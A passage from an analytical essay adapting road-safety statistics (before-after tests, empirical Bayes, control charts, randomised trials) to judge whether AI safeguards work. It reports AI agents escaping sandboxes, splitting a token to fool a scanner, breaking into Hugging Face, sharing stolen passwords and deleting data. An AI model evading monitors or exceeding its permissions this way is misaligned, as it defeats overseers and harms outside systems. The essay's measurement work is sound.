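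A claim OpenAI made on 20 July 2026 shows how much a report of zero incidents can leave out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described problems with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post results on GitHub, although its instructions were to post them only to Slack. On another task, it split an access token into two fragments so that a scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access, trained the model further, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, and restored limited access. It reported that in the several weeks since, it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards".

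OpenAI gave no number of sessions or hours for either period, and no count of serious circumventions before the pause. If the restored model ran long enough to produce two at the old rate, the clean record would raise the probability in the calculation above from 50% to 86%. If limited access cut the expected number to 0.2, the probability would rise only to 55%. There is some reason to think the evidence was more than negligible, since the earlier use was also limited and still produced several failures. When a failure was common before a fix, its absence afterward becomes informative fairly quickly. But the word "serious" leaves room for judgment, and in a small replay test the new safeguards missed some actions, all of which OpenAI rated as low-severity.

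The next day OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It happened during an evaluation in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards described on 20 July to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The break-in therefore didn't test those safeguards, and it should be excluded from both the incidents and the exposure used to judge them. It also doesn't contradict the previous day's statement, which concerned one model restored to limited internal use.

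The break-in does show how little that statement covered. Anyone who took the quiet weeks as evidence about containment at OpenAI in general would have been wrong.

The number of observed incidents also depends on when one counts, because an incident can go undetected for days. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI found evidence of its models' involvement only on 20 July. On 18 July, the company could honestly have said that it had observed no such break-in.

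The break-in also doesn't prove that the safeguards prevented incidents in the other setting. The tasks and conditions differed, and some of the exercises may have been impossible to solve. A fair comparison would need the same tasks run with the safeguards on and off.

### How many incidents it takes to show an improvement

Most safeguards that leave some incidents behind are harder to assess than a perfect one. Road safety researchers face this problem constantly, and one of them, Ezra Hauer, devised a quick way to estimate how much data a before-and-after study needs. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the numbers of accidents before and after, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the lengths of the two periods. The test divides the difference between the two yearly rates by its standard error:

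(x₁/c₁ − x₂/c₂) / √(x₁/c₁² + x₂/c₂²)

The denominator takes this form because a Poisson count's variance equals its mean. A result of 2 or more gives roughly 95% confidence that the rates differ.

*Topic 11 Study Design* (Park and Lord, 2021) includes an example from Hauer in which a road has 61 accidents in the three years before a change and 29 in the two years after. The yearly rate falls by 29%, from 20.3 to 14.5, but that drop is only 1.55 times its standard error. Ninety accidents are too few to be confident of an improvement that size.

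In another example, engineers hope to detect a 10% reduction on roads that average 1.5 accidents per kilometre a year, using three years of data before the change and one year after. They need 330 km of road, with about 495 accidents a year before the change and 446 after. Even then, they will miss a real 10% reduction about half the time, because random variation will push the observed difference below the threshold. For an 80% chance of detecting it, they need 645 km.

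Hauer's formula gives the following requirements when exposure is equal before and after the change. The last column shows the number of runs needed before the change, at Anthropic's rate of one incident per 47,000 runs. The operator would need the same number again afterward.

| True reduction | Incidents needed before | Runs needed before |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 760 | 36 million |
| 25% | 112 | 5.3 million |
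| 50% | 24 | 1.1 million |
| 75% | 9 | 420,000 |
| 90% | 6 | 280,000 |

These requirements give roughly an even chance of showing *any* improvement, which is easier than showing a reduction as large as 90%. The formula is unreliable for the smallest counts, but its answer for a 90% reduction is close to that of the exact test, which five incidents before the safeguard and none after would pass. A laboratory with three or four incidents can hope to confirm a safeguard that nearly eliminates them. It has almost no chance of confirming one that halves them, even though halving the rate of break-ins would be well worth doing.

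The number of incidents required depends on the size of the effect, so rarer incidents need proportionally more exposure. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Intersection Conflict Warning Systems* (2016) estimated that detecting a 10% fall in all crashes at two-lane junctions would take 564 junction-years of data from before the warning signs went up. Rear-end crashes were about a twelfth as common, so detecting a 10% fall in those would take 6,788 junction-years. Each amount of data would include about 1,860 crashes of the relevant type. This is more than the 760 in the table because the agency's method also allows for chance variation at comparison sites.

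More elaborate statistics do not remove the need for data. *Planning sample sizes for before-after accident comparisons* found that full Bayesian models require sample sizes similar to those from a simple calculation. Waiting longer supplies more incidents, but the models and the work may change in the meantime. Pooling records from several laboratories is more promising, if they define incidents the same way and use the same safeguard. Hauer (1983), in *Reflections on methods of statistical inference*, argued that knowledge about many road safety measures was poor largely because conclusive experiments are difficult to conduct, and that such knowledge accumulates gradually.

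### Watching the gaps between incidents

Few operators will wait for a planned review date before looking at the record, and testing it repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. One significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, while twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. Weekly tests on a growing record reuse much of the same data, so their combined chance is lower than that, but it still rises well above 5%.

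Charts of the time between events largely avoid this. After each incident, the operator plots the number of runs since the previous one. If incidents follow a Poisson process with an average gap of *g* runs, the chance that a gap will exceed *t* runs is e^(−t/g). A gap longer than 3*g* therefore has a probability of about 5%, which is the rule of three again. At one incident per 47,000 runs, the limit is 141,000 clean runs. If the safeguard does nothing, the first gap has about a 5% chance of passing that limit, however often the operator checks. This holds only if the operator sets the limit and the starting point in advance and doesn't change them.

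Hospitals use a version called the g chart for rare infections. *How to display results for rare events* (Walberg and Brustad, 2019) describes charts that count the operations between serious surgical infections at a group of Norwegian hospitals. An AI laboratory can likewise count runs instead of days, so that a pause in testing does not lengthen the gap between incidents.

The charts can also warn of deterioration when gaps between incidents become suspiciously short. A single short gap is weak evidence, so with an average of 47,000 runs between incidents and a 1% false-alarm rate, two incidents would have to occur within about 470 runs of each other to trigger a warning. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* describes a more sensitive chart that adds several successive gaps together. With three gaps, the warning comes when their total is less than about 20,500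 runs. Time-between-events charts gain a new observation as soon as an event happens, whereas a monthly count isn't complete until the month ends (*Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring*, 2019).

False alarms still occur over a long enough period. If each gap between incidents has a probability α of triggering a false alarm, the first one comes after 1/α gaps on average, as *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events* (2025) explains in a study of pipeline accidents. At 5%, that is an average of one false alarm every 20 gaps. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) describes another option, in which the operator sets the threshold to keep the chance of any false alarm before a chosen date below a fixed level.

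The weak point for AI is the baseline. *The SQUIRE (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence) guidelines* cites an intensive care unit that had 39 observations from before its intervention to set up its chart. If an AI system had three incidents in 141,006 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from one per 228,000 runs to one per 16,000. A threshold of 141,000 incident-free runs is therefore far too strict if the true rate was at the high end of that range and too lenient if it was at the low end.

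An operator may also want to go on judging the safeguard after a further incident, without starting again from zero. The ratio behind the Bayesian table can do this. With *m* incidents expected if the safeguard does nothing and *k* observed, the ratio in favour of a 90% cut is

e^(0.9m) × 0.1^k

If the safeguard is useless, the average value of this ratio stays at 1 however long the operator watches, and by a theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Assuming the old rate was one incident in 47,000 runs, the ratio reaches 20 after about 156,000 runs with no incidents, or about 277,000 runs with one. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a sequential test for comparing event rates between groups. The test is designed for software companies that give a new release to randomly chosen users and want to withdraw it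 as soon as errors rise.

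## Correcting for regression to the mean

Road safety engineers usually correct for regression to the mean with the empirical Bayes method, which combines a system's own record with the average for a reference population, the group of similar systems it can be treated as drawn from. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but choosing the reference population is much harder. British researchers argued about that choice for years after a national speed camera programme.

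### Combining a record with an average

In *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"*, Hauer (1990) estimates the accident rate at an American level crossing that had two accidents in five years. Crossings with the same road and rail traffic averaged 0.12 accidents over the same period. An estimate from the crossing's own record would rest on only two accidents, and the same method would rate a crossing with no accidents as perfectly safe. The average for similar crossings is more stable but ignores anything unusual about this one. Hauer's weighted average of the two figures is 0.48 accidents, with a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 1.4 if the crossing's record were used alone.

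The calculation needs two figures for the reference population. The average number of incidents per system over the period is *m*. The overdispersion, *a*, measures how much the systems' underlying rates differ: it is 0 if every system has the same rate, and 1 if the standard deviation of the rates equals their mean. An analyst can estimate *a* from the counts, because chance alone would give them a variance of *m*, and real differences between systems add *a* × *m*². For a system with *y* incidents of its own, the estimate is

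w·m + (1 − w)·y, where w = 1/(1 + a·m)

The weight *w* follows from two assumptions. Each system's incidents follow a Poisson distribution around its own underlying rate, and the rates across the population follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that allows for many low rates and a few high ones. Under these assumptions, knowing only that a system belongs to the population is worth as much as having watched it produce 1/*a* incidents in 1/(*a*·*m*) periods. Adding the *y* incidents that it actually had in one period gives a rate of

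(1/a + y) / (1/(a·m) + 1)

which rearranges into the weighted average above.

Suppose a company's 200 deployments of a coding agent average 0.4 destructive actions per deployment each quarter, such as deleting a database without being asked. If *a* is 1, the population data counts as much as observing one destructive action in 2.5 quarters. For a deployment that has four in one quarter, adding the two gives five in 3.5 quarters, so its estimated rate is 1.43 a quarter. The formula gives the same answer, with a weight of 0.71 on the population average of 0.4 and 0.29 on the deployment's own count of four.

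| Destructive actions this quarter | Deployments | Expected next quarter, with no change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 143 | 0.29 |
| One | 41 | 0.57 |
| Two | 12 | 0.86 |
| Three | 3 | 1.14 |
| Four | 1 | 1.43 |

In the earlier example of 1,000 identical deployments, every group returned to the same average. The deployments here really do differ, so the ones with bad records remain worse than the rest, but each group still moves 71% of the way back to 0.4.

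The rarer the incidents, the more the estimate depends on the population. In *Statistical Advice*, a report for Scotland's speed camera programme, Maher (2013) gives an example in which a model predicts 6.1 collisions on a stretch of road over three years. With that many expected, the prediction gets a weight of only 0.24 and the road's own record gets 0.76. A longer record also gets more weight. If the coding deployment had four destructive actions in each of the four quarters of a year, the estimate would be 17 actions in 6.5 quarters, or 2.6 a quarter, and bad luck would be a much less likely explanation.

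### From the estimate to an index of effectiveness

The company now requires a person to approve destructive commands in the deployment that had four incidents, and in the next quarter that deployment has one. The usual measure of such a safeguard is the index of effectiveness, the expected number of incidents with the safeguard divided by the expected number without it. An index below 1 means the safeguard helps. The procedure below condenses the eight steps in lecture notes by Lord (2021).

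1. Estimate *m* and *a* from the reference population. Here they are 0.4 and 1.
2. Calculate the weighted average for the treated system, 1.43, and its variance, which is (1 − *w*) times the estimate, or 0.41.
3. Multiply the estimate by *r*, the number by which incidents should have risen or fallen because of changes in exposure and general trends, and multiply the variance by *r*². This gives π, the number expected without the safeguard, and its variance *V*. If nothing else has changed, *r* is 1.
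4. Count the incidents after the change, λ. For a Poisson count, λ also serves as the estimate of its own variance. Here it is 1.
5. Calculate the index, θ = (λ/π) / (1 + V/π²).
6. Calculate its variance, θ² × (1/λ + V/π²) / (1 + V/π²)², and take the square root to get the standard error.

A simple before-and-after comparison shows a 75% cut, from four incidents to one, but comparing that one incident with the estimate of 1.43 shows a cut of only 30%. The bias correction in step 5 then lowers the index from 0.70 to 0.58. Dividing by an uncertain estimate makes the ratio too high on average, because an underestimate raises the ratio more than an overestimate of the same size lowers it. The correction is large here because the estimate of 1.43 is very uncertain.

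The standard error of the index is 0.53, so the usual range of plus or minus two standard errors runs from below zero to about 1.6. The approval rule could therefore have prevented every incident it faced or made matters considerably worse. Under the Poisson-gamma model, if the rule did nothing, the deployment would still have one destructive action or none in the next quarter 60% of the time.

The standard error is useless when there are no incidents after the change, because the formula gives zero for both the index and its standard error, which would mean the safeguard was certain to prevent every incident. But even if the rule did nothing, this deployment would have a 28% chance of a quarter with no destructive actions.

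Changes in exposure and trend (step 3) can matter more than regression to the mean. In Maher's example, the road had eight injury collisions in the three years before its camera was installed and ten in the eight years after, a 53% fall in the yearly rate. But collisions were falling throughout Scotland, so without the camera the later period should have had only 2.19 times as many, although it was 2.67 times as long. Allowing for that reduces the camera's apparent effect to 43%. Also replacing the eight collisions with the empirical Bayes estimate of 7.55 reduces it to 39.5%.

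An evaluator should not assume that incidents rise in proportion to use. *Costing lives or saving lives* (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2004) uses a model in which collisions on British roads with a 30 mph limit increase with traffic to the power 0.6, so 50% more traffic brings 28% more collisions. An agent's destructive actions may also rise more slowly than its runs, for example if most of the extra runs are routine, but the company would have to estimate this from its own deployments.

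The safeguard may change exposure. Mountain and colleagues estimated that 62 fixed speed cameras reduced injury collisions within 500 metres by 25%. About a fifth of that reduction came from drivers switching to other roads, where collisions may have increased. People who find an approval rule tiresome may also move their work to an agent without one. The company should measure this shift separately, so that it doesn't count all of it as a benefit or unknowingly remove it when adjusting for exposure with *r*.

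### Pooling the treated deployments

An evaluator can rarely tell from one deployment whether a safeguard works, but can do so by pooling many. The evaluator adds up the expected numbers, their variances and the later counts, then calculates a single index from the totals. The table shows the result if every treated deployment had four destructive actions before the rule and the average across them fell to one afterwards.

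| Deployments treated | Corrected index | Standard error | Range of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.53 | below 0 to 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.22 to 1.15 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.36 to 1.03 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.48 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.55 to 0.85 |

The bias correction almost disappears as the total grows, and with 50 deployments the range no longer includes 1. But only about one deployment in 210 would have exactly four destructive actions in a quarter, so finding 50 of them would take a fleet of more than 10,000 deployments.

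A company with 200 deployments would learn more by applying the rule to every deployment with two or more destructive actions. About 16 deployments would qualify, with perhaps 38 destructive actions between them. If that group had eight in the next quarter, the simple comparison would show a 79% cut. But the empirical Bayes estimate for the group is 15.4, so we would expect a 59% fall even if the rule did nothing. The corrected index is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.19. If the rule did nothing, the group would have eight or fewer destructive actions about 5% of the time, so this is reasonably good evidence that the rule helped, but not that it cut destructive actions by close to 79%.

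### What the correction did to Britain's speed camera results

Britain installed speed cameras rapidly between 2001 and 2005, choosing sites partly because they had recently had many collisions. A government evaluation published in 2005 compared collisions at more than 4,000 sites with those in a baseline period, usually the three years before installation. The baseline often overlapped with the years whose collisions had led officials to choose the site, so regression to the mean probably exaggerated the cameras' benefit.

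*The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reviewed the evaluation, including an appendix in which Linda Mountain and Mike Maher applied the empirical Bayes method to the 216 urban sites with enough data. The table shows how far collisions fell below the number expected, first allowing only for the general trend and then also for regression to the mean.

| Type of site and collision | Fall, allowing for trend | Fall, allowing for trend and regression |
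|---|---|---|
| Fixed cameras, all injury collisions | 18.8% | 16.6% |
| Fixed cameras, fatal or serious | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| Mobile cameras, all injury collisions | 26.0% | 19.4% |
| Mobile cameras, fatal or serious | 51.6% | 17.6% |

The correction hardly changed the result for all injury collisions at fixed cameras, but it removed about two-thirds of the apparent fall in fatal or serious collisions at mobile cameras. Serious collisions are much rarer, so chance accounts for more of an unusually bad record. The same pattern should hold for AI safeguards, with the largest corrections for the most serious incidents.

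Maher attributes 10 percentage points of the overall 54% fall in fatal and serious collisions to the general trend, 34 to regression to the mean and 10 to the cameras. Without the cameras, 56 of every 100 collisions would have remained, so preventing 10 of them is an 18% cut. A report could therefore describe the same result as "only 10 points of the fall" or "an 18% reduction".

The earlier study of 62 fixed cameras found much the same. Fatal and serious accidents within 500 metres fell by 34%, and Mountain and colleagues attributed 18 percentage points of that fall to regression to the mean and 11 to the cameras. The 95% confidence interval for the cameras' effect ran from a 26% fall to a 9% rise, so even data from 62 sites were not enough to show that the cameras had reduced these accidents.

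The 216 urban sites were also a poor sample of the whole programme. About two-thirds of the fixed ones were in Staffordshire, where the number of people killed or seriously injured at camera sites had risen by 5.2%, but had fallen by 46.8% at fixed urban sites nationally. More than a third of the mobile sites were in South Wales. The estimates for these sites could therefore be correct and still be weak evidence about cameras elsewhere.

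### The dispute over the reference population

Allsop accepted the statistical theory but thought Mountain and Maher had used the wrong reference population. Their model represented all classified roads with a 30 or 40 mph limit in six counties, and predicted collisions from traffic, length and the number of minor junctions. Under the rules for cameras, a site needed a high number of collisions, a history of speed-related collisions and a certain level of speeding. It also had to be suitable for a camera and unsuitable for other engineering measures. Engineers and police officers who knew the roads then chose from the sites that qualified.

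Allsop thought it very unlikely that the chosen sites differed from ordinary roads only in their recent collisions. He thought they were probably more dangerous on average. If so, some of the difference attributed to bad luck was lasting, the correction for regression to the mean was too large, and the cameras worked better than the corrected figures suggested. Allsop also quotes another analyst's point that allowing for regression to the mean requires an appropriate mean.

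According to Allsop, Mountain and Maher replied that leaving speeding out of the model did not matter, because drivers at camera sites sped about as much as drivers on similar roads nationally. The 62-camera study supports them. Before the cameras, average speed at those sites was 33 mph and 64% of vehicles broke the limit, compared with 31 mph and 59% nationally. But this answers only part of the objection, because two roads with the same average speed can differ in how often speed leads to a crash. One might have a blind bend, for instance, which the local engineers would know about.

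A check that uses no reference population gives Mountain and Maher some further support. Four of the local partnerships that ran the cameras gave Allsop their sites' counts of serious collisions or casualties for the three years *before* the baseline. The total rose from 757 in those years to 910 in the baseline, although the national trend should have reduced it to about 681. If the excess of 229 was bad luck, it would have disappeared without cameras, and regression to the mean would account for a 25% fall. The table applies both corrections to the national figures for people killed or seriously injured.

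| Type of urban site | Allowing for trend only | With the empirical Bayes correction | With the correction from earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 46.8% | 29.8% | 29.1% |
| Mobile | 34.9% | 9.7% | 13.2% |

The earlier years did not indicate a much smaller correction, as they should have if the reference population had led to a gross overestimate of regression. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither set of sites was representative and a road that had really become more dangerous would also show an excess. Allsop settled on higher estimates, 35–40% for fixed urban sites and 15–30% for mobile ones, partly because measured falls in speed suggested a larger effect. Both sets of estimates imply that the uncorrected figures were too high.

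### Choosing a reference population for an AI system

Allsop's objection applies to AI whenever staff use knowledge beyond the incident counts to choose which systems get a safeguard. Suppose that 20 of the company's 200 deployments can delete production data, that these average 1.0 destructive actions a quarter instead of 0.4, and that *a* is again 1. If the deployment that had four is one of them, its expected number without the approval rule is 2.5, not 1.43, and the corrected index is 0.33, not 0.58. The company would have underrated its rule by comparing a risky deployment with safer ones. To check for this, as Mountain and Maher's reply suggests, the company can compare the treated deployment with the others on whatever it can measure, such as permissions, type of task and length of run. If they look alike, it can worry less about which population it used for comparison.

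The opposite mistake is to leave every system with a bad record out of the reference population. Lord warns that this often happens, because a site that meets the criteria for treatment gets treated and so drops out of the comparison. If the company used only deployments with no more than one destructive action, their average would be 0.22 and their counts would vary less than chance predicts. The analyst would conclude that all the deployments had the same underlying rate and expect 0.22 actions from the one that had four. Its single action after the rule would then look like a more than fourfold increase. The analyst should choose systems by their traits and include them whatever their records.

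The reference population can always be defined more narrowly. Hauer gives the example of Smith, a driver in Ontario, where drivers averaged 0.061 accidents in 1984. Learning that Smith is 22 raises the estimate to 0.084, and learning that he is also a man raises it to 0.115. Marital status matters too, but Ontario did not record it. Hauer concludes that the estimate inevitably depends on which data exist and what the analyst thinks is relevant, and that nobody should pretend otherwise. Two competent evaluators may therefore reach different answers about the same safeguard, which is a good reason to choose the reference population before looking at the results.

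Narrower populations are also smaller, and an average from 20 deployments is unreliable. Hauer's remedy is to fit a regression model to a broad population and use it to predict the average for systems with any given combination of traits, even if few such systems exist. This let the camera researchers predict collisions for a road with a particular length and amount of traffic. Lord recommends fitting the model to at least 100 observations, and ideally more than 1,000. D'Agostino, Cafiso and Kiec (2019) also note in *Comparison of Bayesian techniques for the before–after evaluation of the safety effectiveness* that the method needs a large and reliable dataset.

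The company's 200 deployments meet the minimum, but they had only about 80 destructive actions in total. An estimate of *a* from the mean and variance of so few incidents has a standard error of roughly 0.5. If *a* were 0.5, the expected number without the rule would be 1.0 and the rule would seem to have done nothing, while if *a* were 2, the expected number would be 2.0 and the rule would seem to have halved the rate. The variance formula in step 2 leaves out this uncertainty because it treats *m* and *a* as known.

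Reference populations also go out of date. Mountain and colleagues used a statistical model fitted to data from 1980 to 1991. Because roads became about 2% safer each year, they had to reduce its predictions by 24% for a camera installed in January 2001. AI developers may replace a model within months, and the replacement may change behaviour much more than that. If a new model halved destructive actions across the whole fleet in the quarter when the approval rule began, the treated deployment's expected number would fall from 1.43 to 0.71, and its one destructive action would be slightly more than expected. Such a change can be detected in the other deployments if they received the new model at the same time.

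The sandbox escapes of 2026 have no obvious reference population. Only a few laboratories run comparable tests, they define incidents differently, and three or four organisations are too few to estimate how much underlying rates vary. A laboratory could instead treat each test environment as a unit, as engineers treat each stretch of road, and count how often environments with similar permissions and network connections had produced an incident. That would require many environments from several builders. All four of Anthropic's known incidents came from environments built by one partner, so the records would mainly show that this partner's environments were different.

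### The gap between decision and installation

Some of these difficulties disappear if the evaluator can find a period before the safeguard was installed when incidents did not influence the decision to install it. For example, months often pass between choosing a site for a camera and switching it on. The collisions in those months played no part in the choice, so they should reflect the site's usual rate, without the bad luck that drew attention to it.

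Maher cites a 1998 study of 906 sites that received road safety improvements at least six months after the period used to select them. Comparing collisions after the work with those in the selection period suggested a 43% reduction. Comparing them with collisions in the gap between selection and the work suggested 23%, so nearly half of the apparent benefit was regression to the mean.

Allsop (2013), in *Guidance on Use of Speed Camera Transparency Data*, used this idea to avoid needing a reference population. Allsop excluded the years whose collisions had probably influenced the choice of site and used the remaining years, both long before and just before installation, as the baseline. In Warwickshire, fatal or serious collisions near the future camera sites were 114% higher in the excluded years than in the baseline years, relative to the county's total. After installation, they were 32%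 below the baseline. If the excluded years had been the baseline, the cameras would have appeared to cut these collisions by about 68%.

The published data did not show which years had influenced each decision, so Allsop had to assume them. In the first edition, he assumed the three calendar years immediately before the year of installation. After criticism, and with Maher's help, he changed this in the second edition to the first three of the four years before the year of installation, which allows for a typical gap of about 18 months between those years and installation, instead of six. The change reduced the estimated effect on fatal and serious collisions across nine areas from 27% to 22%, according to Road Safety GB's *Experts agree new method to assess camera effectiveness*. Under the first assumption, some of the bad years had remained in the baseline and inflated it.

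The statistician David Spiegelhalter raised a related problem in Understanding Uncertainty's *Speed cameras, regression-to-the-mean, and the Daily Mail (again)*. Allsop's baseline included the calendar year in which each camera was installed. If a camera began working in October or November, that year might include the collisions that prompted its installation. A camera that began in February would already have been working for most of the year. Spiegelhalter would have left the year out. Allsop replied that the decision to install a camera normally came many months before it began working, and that including months with a working camera would, if anything, make its effect look slightly smaller. The disagreement arose because the data came in whole years. An AI operator with dated logs can avoid it by recording when it decided on the safeguard, which incidents it considered and when the safeguard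 started in each deployment.

The gap before the safeguard starts is often useless after a grave incident, because the operator stops the risky work at once. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on the day its review began, so there was no further exposure from which to measure the old rate. The method suits safeguards that take time to build while the system keeps running. The company in the example might need half a quarter to build its approval rule. In that time, the 16 deployments that had 38 destructive actions in their bad quarter should have about eight more if the empirical Bayes estimate is right, or 19 if that quarter was typical. The company could tell fairly clearly from the actual count which figure is closer, and this would also test the reference population.

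Two things can bias this baseline. People may supervise an agent more closely once they know it has deleted something, which makes the gap look safer than normal and the safeguard look less useful. The company may also install the safeguard sooner if another incident occurs. The gap would then tend to end with an incident, which would make its incident rate too high.

### Alternatives to the standard method

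The standard method estimates the population model first and then treats the result as exact. As Skaug (2026) notes in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Generalization of Empirical Bayes for Crash Rate Estimation*, this fixes the model's coefficients, the overdispersion for each type of road, the recorded traffic, and the rate at which crashes increase with exposure. These assumptions are harder to justify when most road segments have no traffic count, as in the Ohio data Skaug analyses. A full Bayesian model estimates all of these quantities together and carries the uncertainty in each through to the final answer. It can also include the treated and untreated systems, before and after the change, in a single analysis.

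With enough data, the extra work of full Bayes may change the results little. Persaud, Lana and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of empirical Bayes and full Bayes approaches*, applied both methods to roads converted from four lanes to three and to rural junctions that had gained traffic signals, and found comparable effects. Full Bayes should matter more for AI operators, who have fewer systems and often incomplete records of exposure. In the 200-deployment example, it would widen the range around the index to reflect the uncertainty about *a*. With only three or four laboratories, its answer would depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions about how much laboratories differ.

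A mixed model is simpler to run with standard software. It gives each system its own underlying rate, drawn from a common distribution, and estimates whether incidents changed more in the treated group than in the untreated one. *Reliable crash analysis* used simulations to compare a negative binomial mixed model, which allows for overdispersion, with several versions of empirical Bayes. Some simulations assigned the treatment at random, and others favoured sites with bad records. The mixed model was the least biased in most cases and kept false alarms at the intended rate, whereas most standard empirical Bayes versions too often found effects when there were none. An empirical Bayes version that let the overdispersion vary was an exception.

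None of these models removes Allsop's objection by itself, because each still depends on finding untreated systems that resemble the treated ones. Daniel Graham and colleagues at Imperial College London addressed selection more directly with a "doubly robust" method. It combines a model of which sites get cameras with a model of how many collisions they have, and gives a sound estimate if either model is right. Using 771 camera sites and 4,787 other points on the road network, they estimated that cameras reduced collisions by an average of 30%, according to Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver 'significant reduction in road traffic accidents'* (2017). RAC Foundation's *Speed camera data* (2019) gives about half that, 14%, for Allsop's analysis of all injury collisions at 551 fixed cameras. The two studies covered different areas and cameras, so the gap does not show which method is better.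 But both allowed for regression to the mean, and an AI operator with far fewer systems should expect its estimate to depend at least as much on its choice of method.

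## Comparing with systems that did not get the safeguard

The empirical Bayes estimate allows for the bad luck that drew attention to a system, but not for a new model, changed tasks, growing use or other repairs made in the same month. Any of these can have a larger effect than the safeguard. In a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic built after its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. Replacing one with the other would therefore reduce the rate in that exercise by 60%, with no change to sandboxes or monitoring. To allow for such changes, an evaluator can compare the system with similar ones that went through the same changes but did not get the safeguard.

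### A ratio of ratios

Suppose a company adds an approval rule to some deployments and leaves others alone. Incidents in the treated group fall from 12 to 4, while those in the untreated group fall from 40 to 32. The untreated group improved by 20% without the rule, so the treated group should have gone from 12 to about 9.6 anyway. It had 4, which gives an index of effectiveness of 4/9.6, or 0.42. In general, the index is

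(treated after / treated before) / (untreated after / untreated before)

The range around it is wide. The logarithm of the index has a standard error of about

√(1/12 + 1/4 + 1/40 + 1/32) = 0.62

so the 95% interval runs from 0.42 divided by 3.4 to 0.42 multiplied by 3.4, or from 0.12 to 1.4. The rule may have prevented 88% of incidents or increased them by 40%. Nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from the treated group's four later incidents, so adding more untreated deployments would hardly help. Even an unlimited number would only narrow the interval to between 0.13 and 1.3. Doubling all four counts would bring the upper end just below 1.

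The formula does not work if any count is zero. If the treated group had gone from 12 incidents to none, the evaluator could instead calculate the probability that all 12 would fall in the earlier period by chance alone. That probability is about 0.2%, given the untreated group's record.

The method assumes that, without the safeguard, both groups' incidents would have changed by the same proportion. An evaluator can check this by calculating the same ratio for successive periods before the safeguard. The ratio should stay close to 1, and small departures matter in a large study. In an example from Lord, engineers want to estimate a 10% reduction in crashes with a standard error of 5 percentage points. They need about 700 earlier crashes at the treated sites if they assume nothing else changed, but 1,222 if they use a comparison group that had 5,000. Most of the increase comes from allowing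 for a typical difference of 3% between the two groups' trends, since about 790 would be enough if the trends matched exactly.

If the company chose the treated deployments for their bad records, a comparison group does not correct for regression to the mean, so the company also needs an empirical Bayes estimate. If that estimate were 8 incidents instead of 12, the expected number without the rule would be 6.4 and the index would be about 0.63. The company should use rates instead of counts if exposure grew faster in one group than in the other.

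Systems without new safeguards were hard to find after the incidents of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all tightened their controls within weeks, so comparing them would measure only the difference between their sets of controls. Environments that were still paused couldn't serve as a comparison either, because they had no exposure to the risk.

### Assigning the safeguard at random

An operator can create its own comparison group by having software randomly choose which runs get the safeguard. Both groups then have the same models, tasks and repairs over the same period, and neither starts with a worse record except by chance. The difference between their incident rates estimates the safeguard's effect on runs of that kind.

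Randomisation removes bias, but the comparison still needs many runs because incidents are rare. The table shows roughly how much exposure is needed for a 50% chance of detecting a safeguard that halves the incident rate, if runs without it cause one incident per 47,000. It also covers two variants described below, staging and switching.

| Design | Total runs | Incidents expected in unprotected runs |
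|---|---|---|
| Half of runs unprotected | 2.3 million | 24 |
| One-tenth of runs unprotected | 7.9 million | 17 |
| Five groups, with one more protected each month | 4.2 million | 45 |
| Safeguard on or off by the week, first day discarded | 2.6 million | 28 |

A laboratory could not justify letting its agents break into two dozen outside systems to test whether a monitor halves the rate of break-ins. Withholding a safeguard is easier to defend when the harm is small and reversible, or when the safeguard might do more harm than good. Meta delays enforcement on a small subset of content that breaks its rules, to measure the effect of enforcement. The delay lasts at most seven days and never applies to severe violations such as child exploitation imagery. An AI operator could similarly block minor rule-breaking, such as editing files outside an assigned folder, in only a random subset of runs,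 while blocking network escapes in every run.

Random assignment can also fail if runs affect one another. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries on a message board, so an unprotected agent could have passed a stolen password to a protected one, making the safeguard look less effective. Randomly assigning whole groups of agents, with each group isolated from the others, avoids this but leaves far fewer units to compare.

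Other safeguards in place during a trial can change what it measures. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports an experiment that cut users' exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70%. Around the same time, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures for all users because of the 2020 US election. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) cites an estimate that these measures reduced the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. The comparison was still fair, but it measured the effect of adding more filtering to the emergency measures. Similarly, a monitor tested while staff are watching every run may seem to add little, but matter more once staff stop watching.

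### Two trials of a content filter

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes two randomised trials of 100,000 users each, in which Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, tested filters for offensive content. In the first, the filter hid a comment if a member had reported it and a model predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. Nextdoor released the filter in five waves between August and October 2022. Users entered the trial when they opened a thread containing such a comment, and software then assigned half of them to the filter. Each wave had its own control group, so the result did not depend on comparisons between waves.

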